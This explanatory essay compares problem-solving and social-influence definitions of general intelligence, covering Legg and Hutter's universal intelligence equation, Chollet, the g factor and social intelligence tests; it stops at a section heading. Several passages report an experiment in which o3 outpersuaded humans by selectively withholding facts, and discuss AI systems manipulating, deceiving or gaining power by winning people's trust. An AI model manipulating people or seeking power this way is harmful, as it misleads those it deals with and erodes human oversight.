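# Problem-solving and social influence as competing definitions of general intelligence

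## What are the two definitions of general intelligence?

General intelligence is the capacity to do well at many different kinds of mental work, while a narrower skill covers only one. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people for more than a century, biologists have looked for it in apes and monkeys, and since the 2000s AI researchers have used the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a machine that would have it. General intelligence has no settled definition. Gignac and Szodorai (2024) observe in *Defining intelligence* that a widely accepted definition has been hard to reach for human intelligence, and that the same difficulty has carried over to machines. Most definitions in use are about the ability to solve problems, but a rival idea, which few people write down as a definition, is about the ability to influence other minds.

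Imagine two AI systems, a solver and a talker. The solver proves new theorems, finds faults in software and works out why a bridge is cracking, but it cannot persuade anyone. Its explanations bore people and it loses every negotiation. The talker can win over a hostile committee, calm a crowd and sell a bad car, but it fails at school algebra. Most people would probably call the solver more intelligent, but hesitate over which they would less like to have as an opponent.

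On the problem-solving definition, general intelligence is the ability to find correct or effective solutions to a wide range of new problems. On the influence definition, it is the ability to change what other agents believe and do across a wide range of social situations. The solver is easily the more intelligent system on the first definition, and the talker is on the second. On a third definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments by any means, both systems have some general intelligence. The first two definitions both require breadth. Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* classes theorem-proving and algebraic calculation, along with chess, as "narrow AI", so a program that only proved theorems would have little general intelligence even on the problem-solving definition. The same is true on the influence definition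 of a program that could only sell insurance.

### Who defines intelligence as problem-solving

The problem-solving definition has a long history in psychology. In a 1937 book on aptitude testing, the psychologist Walter Bingham took intelligence to mean "the ability of an organism to solve new problems" (quoted in Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann, 2020).

The best-known modern statement dates from 1994, during a public quarrel over *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ and American society. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted a summary of what researchers in the field believed, and the *Wall Street Journal* printed it. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) called intelligence "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. Gottfredson invited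 131 academics to sign. A hundred replied in time, and 52 of them signed. Of the 48 who declined, only seven did so because they thought the statement did not represent the mainstream, and four disputed the concept of general intelligence itself. Gottfredson chose the invitees, some of them from the editorial board of the journal *Intelligence*, so the count is better evidence about that research community than about psychology at large. The statement does not list getting other people to do things as part of intelligence. That ability would presumably belong with the personality traits and special talents that the statement describes as important for success in many jobs, and which it notes some scholars choose to call other "intelligences".

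AI researchers adopted much the same idea. The 2007 book that gave AGI its name, edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, defines it as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can "solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were built. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) still uses this definition as a starting point. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, went further and made the definition its purpose. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes the company's 2022 description of itself, in which AGI meant "more general and capable problem-solving systems". Google DeepMind has since reworded the page, though it still promises progress by "solving some of the hardest scientific and engineering challenges".

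A more recent definition reflects the same outlook without using the word "problem". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as an AGI if it is at least as skilled as a well-educated adult, across an equally wide range of mental abilities. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the standard classification of human mental abilities, which psychologists derived from scores on mental tests.

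### Where the influence definition comes from

Hardly anyone offers the influence definition as a complete account of intelligence. It combines ideas from several fields. Psychologists have long complained that intelligence tests miss the ability to handle people. Some primatologists hold the social intelligence hypothesis, which claims that primate intelligence evolved mainly to meet the demands of living in groups. Writers on AI risk worry about a system that could get its way by influencing the people in charge, without exceptional scientific ability. Most of these people want to correct the problem-solving definition rather than replace it. On its own, the influence definition would rate a persuasive talker as highly intelligent even if it could not do simple algebra. As a correction, it only has to identify something that the problem-solving definition leaves out.

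A defender of the problem-solving definition can say that it already covers social influence, because winning over a juror is a problem and changing her mind solves it. Pennachin and Goertzel come close to this position. They describe a person with strong logical ability and poor social intelligence who could, in principle, solve a difficult social problem, but only in a slow and over-intellectual way, where a socially gifted person would do it quickly and by intuition. That slowness matters in conversation because, as Burnell and colleagues point out, a correct response often has to be timely as well. A perfect reply to an insult is worth little days later. The social-influence definition can also cover problem-solving, since a persuasive person who needs a theorem can talk a mathematician into proving it.

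So the definitions overlap as worded, but they differ in which abilities people have in mind when they use them. Burnell and colleagues, for example, work from the problem-solving tradition but include a wide range of abilities. They divide general intelligence into ten faculties and list problem solving and social cognition separately. They define social cognition as the ability to process social information and to respond "appropriately" in social situations, but behaviour can be effective without being appropriate, as a successful confidence trickster's is. Persuasion appears in the last part of an appendix, as one of four social skills alongside cooperation, negotiation and deception.

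### Understanding people and influencing them

Social understanding means working out what others think, feel and intend, while social influence means changing what they believe or do. A shy novelist may understand people very well but have very little influence over them, although both abilities are commonly called "people skills".

The best-studied part of social understanding is theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, including beliefs that differ from one's own. Psychologists usually test it with a false-belief story. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box while she is gone. A child who says Sally will look in the basket seems to understand that she has a false belief. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) questions this inference, because a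 child could also answer correctly by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without thinking about beliefs. The child also only observes Sally and doesn't have to influence her.

They therefore built a game in which the player has to influence another mind. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things the target may care about, which makes nine facts, and the target doesn't know four of them. At first the target prefers a proposal that the persuader doesn't want. If it learns all the facts, it switches to another that the persuader doesn't want either. To win, the persuader has to disclose two particular facts and withhold others, and which ones depends on what the target already knows and what it values. In one condition the persuader could see the target's knowledge and values, and in the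 other it had to ask about them or infer them.

In the first experiment, Moore and colleagues used a program as the target of persuasion. It answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing, and changed its choice only when new facts served the values they had assigned to it, so charm had no effect. People and o3, an older reasoning model from OpenAI, tried to persuade it. o3 did very well when it was shown the target's knowledge and values, but no better than chance when it had to discover them. People did moderately well in both conditions. In later experiments, the targets were people, who first played an assigned role and later acted on their own views. o3 outperformed the human persuaders with these targets, and its lead was statistically significant in the conditions that gave persuaders information about the target's mind.

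This is probably because people, unlike the program, respond to rhetoric and like to cooperate, so a persuader can succeed without understanding well what they think. The experiments cover only one AI model, which is no longer a leading one, and failing to ask the right questions is different from failing to understand the answers. But they do show influence without the understanding it seems to require, so it is unsafe to infer one from the other. A system that fails tests of theory of mind may still be very persuasive.

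Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any deliberate change of another's attitudes or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. A doctor who talks a patient out of smoking by explaining the risks persuades without manipulating. A salesman who exploits a widow's loneliness manipulates her, even if everything he says is true. The influence definition covers both cases because it doesn't specify how the change is brought about. The game just described is a borderline case, since the persuader can win without lying, but the target ends up with a proposal it would have rejected had it known all the facts. Burnell and colleagues count hiding one's intentions to mislead others as deception, and by that standard much ordinary salesmanship is deceptive.

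### Ability, inclination and position

How much influence someone has depends on their ability, their inclination to use it, and their position, meaning the office, money or audience that gives it effect. A gifted orator who hates politics may change nobody's vote, and a dull man may change millions because he owns a television network. If he sells the network, he loses that influence but is as intelligent as before, so the influence definition has to refer to the ability alone.

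AI researchers already separate ability from inclination, which they usually call "propensity". Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, and leave propensities out of their taxonomy for other work to address. The AI safety textbook chapter *Intelligence* also treats propensity as a separate variable, and adds another for how autonomously a system operates. Autonomy is part of a system's position. For example, a model that drafts letters for a human to approve has less room to influence people than the same model sending them itself.

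Ability is harder to separate from position in machines than in people. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole AI system, including its built-in tools, and admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Influence raises the same problem. If a chatbot has access to years of a user's messages, its knowledge of the user could count as part of its ability or as a privilege that somebody gave it. In the first experiment, o3 excelled when it could see into the target's mind and was left guessing when it could not. A company that supplies its chatbot with a user's history may be giving it a similar view, and a test without that history could badly underrate what the chatbot will do in use.

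### Benchmarks

AI developers mostly compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Benchmarks suit algebra because a computer can quickly check the answers. Influence is much harder to test with fixed tasks because people react to what the system does, get bored and differ from one another. Burnell and colleagues find many useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in areas that include social cognition. Moore and colleagues add that theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models mostly have the model read a story about a character without interacting with anyone.

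### Is the choice of definition a choice of values?

Two people may disagree about whether the solver or the talker is more intelligent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that such disagreements are partly about values. They treat intelligence as what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. To call someone healthy, for example, is to describe the condition of her body and also to approve of it. Similarly, whoever defines intelligence has to decide which behaviour deserves praise, and whoever designs a test has to decide again when choosing the questions. AGI requires a further judgement because people propose to build it, and what is worth building is a political and ethical question. They conclude that every definition of AGI depends on assumptions, open or hidden, about what is valuable to some group of people.

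Their examples are persuasive. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work", which excludes unpaid work. One influential framework, *Levels of AGI*, excludes physical tasks without explanation, while a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter an average American home and make coffee. Their most relevant point here is that most benchmarks test an agent alone, and that researchers who tested agents among other agents would direct their money and effort differently.

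Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not support the influence definition, though. In the preprint of their paper, they use "social intelligence" as the philosopher John Dewey did, to mean the way a democracy solves its problems through open deliberation and dissent. Anyone or anything that could swing any vote by talking would threaten that process.

Some researchers try to avoid the issue by treating a definition only as a shared measure. *Levels of AGI* takes this approach, seeking a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that these are different purposes, and that the best measure of progress need not be the best measure of risk. Choosing a measure of risk requires deciding which risks matter most. This seems right, since a scale that ranks the solver far above the talker may accurately predict which of them will help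 an engineer but not which could defraud a pensioner.

A better defence of the problem-solving definition concedes the point about values and appeals to evidence that some definitions predict more than others. Gottfredson (1998), in *The General Intelligence Factor*, reports that most experts use the general factor, a statistical measure of what different mental tests have in common, as their working definition of intelligence. She defends this definition by arguing that it predicts success in life. The influence definition has no comparably established test. People with quite different values could still agree that this counts in favour of the problem-solving definition.

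The defence has limits, some of which appear in Gottfredson's own summary. The 1994 statement describes the relation between IQ and people's performance as very strong in education and military training, but only moderate, if robust, in social competence. The measure is therefore less useful to someone who cares mainly about social outcomes, and which outcomes to care about is again a question of values. The findings also may not carry over to machines. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so one test is informative about the rest, but nothing guarantees the same pattern in a machine. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to demonstrate how their ten faculties relate to an AI system's performance in the real world.

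The textbook chapter *Intelligence* recommends giving up the word for most purposes and speaking of capabilities instead. A system that can manipulate people is dangerous whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. This is sensible advice for safety work, and it avoids arguments about which systems count as intelligent. But it doesn't settle whether a laboratory with a limited budget should test for algebra or persuasion first. Laboratories will probably keep relying on the old definitions to make that choice, even without stating them.

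## Does defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals settle the dispute?

Defining general intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, by whatever means, counts both a proof and a won vote, but it doesn't settle whether the solver or the talker is more intelligent. The best-known version of this definition comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) takes definitions of human intelligence that experts had proposed, extracts what they have in common and turns it into an equation. The equation covers both puzzles and people, but it also gives every environment a weight, and the choice of weights determines whether the solver or the talker scores higher.

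### How the equation works

Legg and Hutter treat every test as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. A negotiation has the same form. The actions are sentences, the observations are the other side's replies, and the reward comes when the other side signs.

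An agent's universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, a rule that sets the probabilities of the next observation and reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. Σ sums over all the environments that respect the cap and that a computer could in principle simulate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with every extra bit.

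Equal weights are impossible, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58. If simple environments carry more weight, an agent that reasons this way will be rewarded for it on average.

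The measure ranks agents mostly as one would want. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes the best possible use of its experience, scores highest, but no computer could run it. Nobody can calculate an exact score either, since no program can compute K for every environment.

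In the equation, a reward counts the same whether the agent earned it by solving a problem, such as writing a proof, or by influencing people, such as flattering them. Both abilities therefore count toward the agent's intelligence.

### Why the weights decide

Suppose there are only two environments, a puzzle that takes 10 bits to describe and a social situation that takes 30. The solver gets the full reward in the puzzle and nothing in the social situation, and the talker does the reverse. The solver scores 2^(−10), about one in a thousand, and the talker scores 2^(−30), about one in a billion, so the puzzle counts 2^20, or about a million, times as much. Even a poor solver who gets a hundredth of the puzzle's reward would score about ten thousand times as high as a talker who gets the full social reward. With these weights, the goal-achievement definition ranks the solver above the talker,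 as the problem-solving definition does.

The toy case is a little unfair because it compares one puzzle with one social situation. A million different 30-bit social situations would balance the puzzle, and that many may exist, since there are about a billion strings of 30 bits. But most short programs presumably don't describe anything social, and many of the 30-bit ones are longer puzzles. The total weight of social situations depends on how many environments of each length contain somebody to influence.

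Legg and Hutter weight environments by their complexity, not their difficulty. They note that a very complex environment can also be very easy, if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. A lonely man who agrees to anything is easy to persuade, but describing him would take a very long program, so he gets almost no weight. A hostile committee gets almost none for the same reason.

How complex a social environment is depends on who is in it. A player that copies its opponent's last move takes only a few lines of code to describe, and the opponent can influence it, since cooperating now makes it cooperate next time. A particular person with forty years of memories would take far more. Even if 1,000 bits were enough to describe her, which is surely far too few, the 10-bit puzzle would count about 10^298 times as much as she does.

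A possible loophole is that Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program and not its running time, so a short program that stated some laws of physics and ran for billions of simulated years might produce people. The program would still need extra bits to pick out one of them and have her interact with the agent. In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) accept that some randomly generated environments might contain intelligent life, but they put the probability at almost zero for many ways of writing the programs. This is their judgement, not the result of a calculation, but it seems reasonable.

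Attempts to build such a test support the same conclusion. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, describe a test in which the agent moves between cells where two other characters, Good and Evil, leave positive and negative rewards. When the designers generated these characters at random, with simple ones more likely, the characters were so unsophisticated that hardly any social behaviour appeared. People who took a prototype of the test scored about the same as fairly simple learning algorithms. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), a Spanish master's thesis, attributes much of this to the weighting towards simplicity, which makes environments that require higher mental abilities extremely rare. However, the human scores are weaker evidence than they appear,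 because Good and Evil only repeated a fixed sequence of moves in the prototype, so even a very persuasive person could not have influenced them.

### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter's equation assumes a "reference machine", an idealised computer that fixes the language. Any such machine can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant number of bits. But because the weights are powers of two, a 20-bit change in K changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Someone who thinks people matter more than puzzles could design a machine with a built-in command for "a person who wants something". If the social situation took 10 bits on that machine and the puzzle took 30, the talker would win by the same margin as the solver did before.

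Legg and Hutter admit that changing the machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple. This may well be true of agents that are good at nearly everything, but the solver and the talker are each much better at some tasks than others, and the weights matter most for such agents. *AI Evaluation* (2014) traces the problem to the enormous weight on very small environments, which makes the definition depend heavily on the machine that generates them.

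Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can push AIXI's score close to zero, a result that damages Hutter's own theory. They construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever, while any other first action leads to full reward for ever. They then choose a reference machine that gives nearly all the weight to this environment, say 99.9 per cent. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, however well it does everywhere else. By a similar construction, an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

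They call the machines in these proofs unnatural, and it would be silly to infer that doing nothing is as intelligent as doing mathematics. But the change in language is not very large, since adding about ten bits to the description of every other environment is enough to cut its weight to a thousandth. Nobody has found a satisfactory account of what a natural machine would be. Requiring a machine to be easy to translate into some standard one would still leave somebody to choose the standard.

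Appealing to Occam's razor doesn't help settle the dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by how well an agent decides in a wide range of environments, but rejects the razor as a reason for how those environments are weighted. Even someone who accepts the razor should hesitate to use it this way, because it is advice about which explanation to believe, and it doesn't follow that success with simple things is worth more than success with people.

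### Filling the test with other minds

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues kept averaging over environments but changed how likely each environment is. They argue that because intelligence evolved among other living things, a definition should place the agent among others of similar intelligence. They call their alternative the Darwin-Wallace distribution, after the discoverers of natural selection.

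The procedure starts by randomly choosing an environment with room for several agents, and agents to put in it. Simple environments and simple agents are the most likely to be chosen, as in Legg and Hutter's scheme. The agents then act and collect rewards. At each step any agent may die, and the risk is higher for agents with a lower average reward so far. New agents replace the dead. The whole environment also changes from time to time while the agents stay, so an agent adapted to only one environment loses its advantage. After many steps, the survivors should be agents that cope well with each other, and an agent's intelligence is how well it does among them.

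This comes much closer to the influence definition. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues expect the survivors to need "mind-reading" and "manipulation", by which they mean forming a picture of another individual and using it to compete or cooperate. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues add that the other agents matter a great deal, since the abilities that help in a society of dull agents may differ from those that help among humans. An agent that has learned to outwit evolved programs might do very badly in human company. Success among others also doesn't always involve influence. If several agents race for the same reward, the fastest may win without changing what any of the others believes or does.

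The larger difficulty is that someone still has to choose the weights. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution yields infinitely many definitions, depending on the number of agents and how long the selection runs, and that increasing either makes the definition more social. They also note that some reference machine could, in theory, give Legg and Hutter's equation roughly the same weights as theirs. So the two proposals have the same form and differ over how much other minds should count. The distribution is also impossible to compute in practice, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest certifying agents with an easy test instead, then including those agents in a harder one.

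### Chollet's alternative

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks it is a mistake to measure intelligence by success. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks are from the old. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent is the one that ends up more skilled. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of training data. Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of the public getting access, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

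Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents. He argues that a measure of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, that preferring one range to another is subjective, and that AI researchers should choose the tasks that matter to humans. This at least makes the choice of weights explicit. An agent that learns quickly from experience also collects more reward on Legg and Hutter's measure, so the two definitions otherwise differ mainly on whether an agent deserves credit for what it knew at the start.

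That matters for social skills because Chollet lists theory of mind among the knowledge that humans probably have from birth. He thinks a fair test should assume such knowledge and not reward it. A naturally charming person would therefore get no credit for her innate charm, but she would get credit for learning to bargain in a foreign market after three visits. The definition could include many tasks of this kind, since dealing with people matters to humans. But Chollet wants the test to avoid language and everything else that people have to learn, which excludes nearly all persuasion. The test he built consists of visual puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle and not general intelligence.

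Chollet says that his is not the "one true" definition and that he wants it to guide research. It has clear merits for that purpose, but it is a poor guide to influence, because a seller's skill affects the customer regardless of how the seller acquired it. A model that needed millions of examples to learn to persuade may deserve little credit for intelligence on Chollet's definition, even though it persuades people just as well as a model that needed only a few.

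### Are rulers the most intelligent people alive?

Most people who use the goal-achievement definition do so without the equation, and in that form it implies that the most powerful people are the most intelligent. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence in conversation as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that, by the same reasoning, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. He grants that such people are clever, but they are not what anyone means by superintelligence.

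Intelligence could instead be defined as abstract reasoning, but that definition doesn't pick out the powerful at all. Patel suspects that extreme power correlates even less with abstract reasoning than with height, and remarks that physicists are not running the world. He gives no figures, and how test scores relate to leadership is an empirical question.

Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust needed to make large numbers of people work together. Trump is powerful because the American government gives him authority, and hundreds of millions of people regard that government as legitimate. Patel thinks intelligence has its effect through groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist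 ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world.

The objection works well against the conversational version of the definition but much less well against Legg and Hutter's, which averages performance over many environments. Holding the presidency is only one of them. Comparing Stalin with a physicist on their measure would mean starting both in many different lives, most of which would not give them the power Stalin had. One commenter on Patel's post similarly argued that intelligence is a capability, not an outcome.

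Legg and Hutter themselves had distinguished intelligence from success, using a game as an example. A man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks "yes or no?" about each one. Whoever answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say yes every time, but doesn't know that saying yes to this one will get him shot. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern may say no and live.

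Part of the objection still holds, because Stalin was a cobbler's son who had to acquire his position, and that presumably took ability as well as luck and ruthlessness. If winning trust and authority is a skill, it should count as intelligence under the goal-achievement definition, and a ruler who started without power should score fairly high. Someone who finds this absurd is probably thinking of intelligence as problem-solving.

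Other replies defended the importance of intelligence to power. One commenter asked whether Trump would achieve more with ten extra IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence can contribute strongly to power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, because charisma, ambition and a taste for risk also matter. This is sensible, but it assumes the problem-solving definition. Under the influence definition, whatever part of charisma is an ability counts as part of intelligence rather than a separate factor.

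The replies about AI are more troubling for Patel's conclusion. In a long reply beneath a copy of the post, one commenter argues that human abilities are divided among people, so a great physicist may be an idiot about society while a politician has no idea what physics makes possible. An AI with the right training could in principle combine the physicist's understanding with the politician's feel for people, and thousands of copies could work together. Another commenter observed that AI systems can copy themselves and share memories, so a single AI is already a kind of group. Neither reply shows that the copies would cooperate or that people would give them authority. The second question is the important one on Patel's own account, because if power rests on trust, an automated firm also needs the trust of customers, lenders and officials. A system that was very good at winning trust could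 then gain power without great scientific ability. Patel says that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has.

### Keep the word, split it or drop it

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell debated on the Munk Debates podcast whether the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks of our time. Russell argued that it is. Mitchell disagreed, partly because she thought a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. In her view, a machine that used up all the energy in the universe on some simple task would lack common sense and so should not be called superhumanly intelligent. Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as well as beneficial ones, and that it is very hard to write down what people value as a single objective.

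Russell and Mitchell seem to have used "intelligent" in different senses. Russell's was close to the goal-achievement definition, while Mitchell's included social understanding and perhaps a readiness to act on it. The machine in her example could be stupid in her sense but intelligent enough in Russell's to be unstoppable. It could also understand exactly what people had meant and do something else.

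One remedy is to keep the single broad definition and ask everyone who uses it to say which environments count, and how much. This suits people who worry about what a system could bring about by any route, including routes nobody has thought of. But a single score doesn't show how the agent earned it. With suitable weights, the solver and the talker could score the same, even though a bank would need very different precautions against each.

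Another option is to split the concept of intelligence in two. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) recounts how Rudolf Carnap did this with probability in the middle of the twentieth century, when philosophers were arguing over what the word meant. Carnap concluded that they were talking about two things, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run. He named them probability1 and probability2, and held that no broader concept covered both. Problem-solving and social influence could be separated in the same way, though the parallel isn't perfect, since the goal-achievement definition does cover both, and a negotiator also has to solve problems. Chen instead proposes one definition for humans and machines, which combines predicting the future accurately with benefiting from the predictions. But splitting the concept would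 let people say that a system is strong in one ability and weak in the other without first agreeing on how to weigh the two.

The third remedy is to stop using the word "intelligence". The AI safety textbook chapter mentioned earlier recommends speaking of capabilities instead. Others who work on catastrophic risk agree, arguing that "intelligence" makes people think of consciousness, or gives them an excuse to dismiss the danger because nobody can define the term. "Superhuman capabilities" could replace "superintelligence", and writers could then name the capabilities they mean: long-term planning, scientific research, manipulation, deception.

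One drawback of a list like this, raised in discussion of the proposal, is that it makes the abilities look optional, so a sensible listener will ask why anyone would build a machine that is good at deception. One answer is that several companies are trying to build systems that are good at everything. Another is that some abilities may develop together even if nobody wants them all, since a model that is useful to people and good at predicting them already has much of what it needs to deceive them.

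## Do intelligence tests capture the ability to influence people?

Psychologists can check whether different abilities develop together in people. An intelligence test consists of puzzles, word meanings and sums, and getting a high score doesn't require persuading anyone. The score would still be informative about influence if people who did well on the test also tended to be good at getting others to believe and do things. If that link were strong enough, the same people would almost always be good at both, and it would matter little, at least for humans, whether intelligence was defined as problem-solving or social influence.

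### The general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. He proposed that a single general factor, which he called g, explained the pattern, and he worked out how to extract it from a table of correlations.

Suppose a large group of people take tests of vocabulary, number series and mental rotation, which means imagining how a shape looks when turned. Vocabulary correlates 0.56 with number series and 0.48 with rotation, and number series correlates 0.42 with rotation. (A correlation of 1 means that scores on the two tests rise in perfect step, and 0 means that they show no such tendency.) If the tests have only one factor in common, the correlation between any two of them should equal the product of their correlations with the factor, which psychologists call loadings. With a, b and c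 as the loadings of the three tests, that gives

a × b = 0.56, a × c = 0.48, b × c = 0.42

Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives a² = 0.64, so vocabulary has a loading of 0.8. The same calculation gives loadings of 0.7 for number series and 0.6 for rotation. A person's g score is then a weighted average of her test scores, in which vocabulary counts most.

A single general factor can nearly always be made to fit three tests, so checking it requires a fourth. Suppose the fourth is reading comprehension, and its correlations with number series and rotation imply a loading of 0.7. Since vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, the two should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The actual correlation would probably be higher, say 0.75, because both tests are about words. The excess is evidence of a second, narrower factor for verbal ability beneath the general one.

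The calculation doesn't show what g is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson, one of his critics, showed that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on a large random sample of small, independent abilities, because any two tests would then share some of them.

The method can miss the ability to influence people for two reasons. First, g depends on which tests are included. Without a test of selling, g will be the same whether good salesmen are good or bad at number series. Second, the method detects only differences between people. Nearly every adult can hold a conversation, take turns and notice when a friend is annoyed. These are considerable abilities, but they contribute little to those differences because almost everyone has them.

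### What the standard batteries leave out

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, extends the same reasoning to hundreds of tests. Carroll re-analysed more than 460 sets of test data for a 1993 book and arranged the results in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as spelling or remembering a list of digits. The middle layer contains the broad abilities, including reasoning about unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge, working memory, visual processing and processing speed. The top layer is the general factor, although Horn never accepted that it was more than a statistical average.

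Persuasion, negotiation, leadership and deception are not among the broad abilities. Some versions of the theory include a narrow ability for understanding gestures and facial expressions, but the best-known test batteries don't measure it. David Wechsler's adult test comes closest, with questions about the reasons for social rules and customs, but a person could answer all of them perfectly and still be unable to persuade someone to do something.

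The lack of a persuasion factor in Carroll's classification is weak evidence about the mind, because a classification derived from test scores can only include abilities that somebody tested. Persuasion is hard to measure with a written test, so few of Carroll's data sets could have revealed a factor for it. Hendrycks and colleagues later based their AGI score on the same theory, so it has the same gap.

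### Attempts to test social intelligence

In 1920 Edward Thorndike, an American pioneer of educational testing, distinguished social intelligence from the mechanical and abstract kinds. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (Liu, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) quotes his definition of it as the ability to "understand and manage" people of either sex and any age, and to deal with them wisely. Because it includes managing people, this is the closest early psychology came to defining intelligence as influence, though the requirement to act wisely would exclude a swindler. Thorndike's example was the best mechanic in a factory, who may fail as a foreman because he can't handle the men. He also doubted that laboratory tests would reveal this ability, since using it requires real people to respond to.

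Later definitions of social intelligence often kept understanding people but dropped managing them. Liu and colleagues contrast Thorndike's definition with that of the psychologist Wedeck, who defined social intelligence as the capacity to judge people's feelings, moods and motivations correctly. Philip Vernon's definition is closer to Thorndike's because it includes getting along with others, but it still leaves out managing them. AI researchers seem to have repeated the pattern. Liu and colleagues reviewed 176 publications on AI systems for interpreting human behaviour. Every system dealt with social perception and 95 per cent with reasoning about it, but only 41.8 per cent dealt with social interaction.

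Psychologists at George Washington University developed the first widely used test, the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, in the 1920s. It asked people to choose the best response to an awkward social situation, remember names and faces, identify the state of mind behind a remark and recognise the best ending to a joke. Most of it was written and multiple choice. Critics soon pointed out that people who did well on it also tended to do well on ordinary intelligence tests. In 1937 Robert Thorndike (Edward's son) and Saul Stein concluded that it depended so heavily on skill with words and ideas that this obscured any differences in social intelligence.

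The test may have been a bad one that measured reading instead of social skill, or that result may have come from a fairly good test because social skill is mostly ordinary intelligence. Wechsler took the second view, that social intelligence is just general intelligence applied to social situations. In one part of his own test, people arranged cartoon panels into a story, often about people, and he did not think that doing this well required a separate ability.

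Wechsler's view is the psychological version of the argument that winning over a juror is just another problem to solve. The evidence available to him could not settle whether he was right, because it all came from tests that asked people what they would do. Someone may know what to say to an angry customer but say it in a tone that makes things worse.

### Emotional intelligence as an ability

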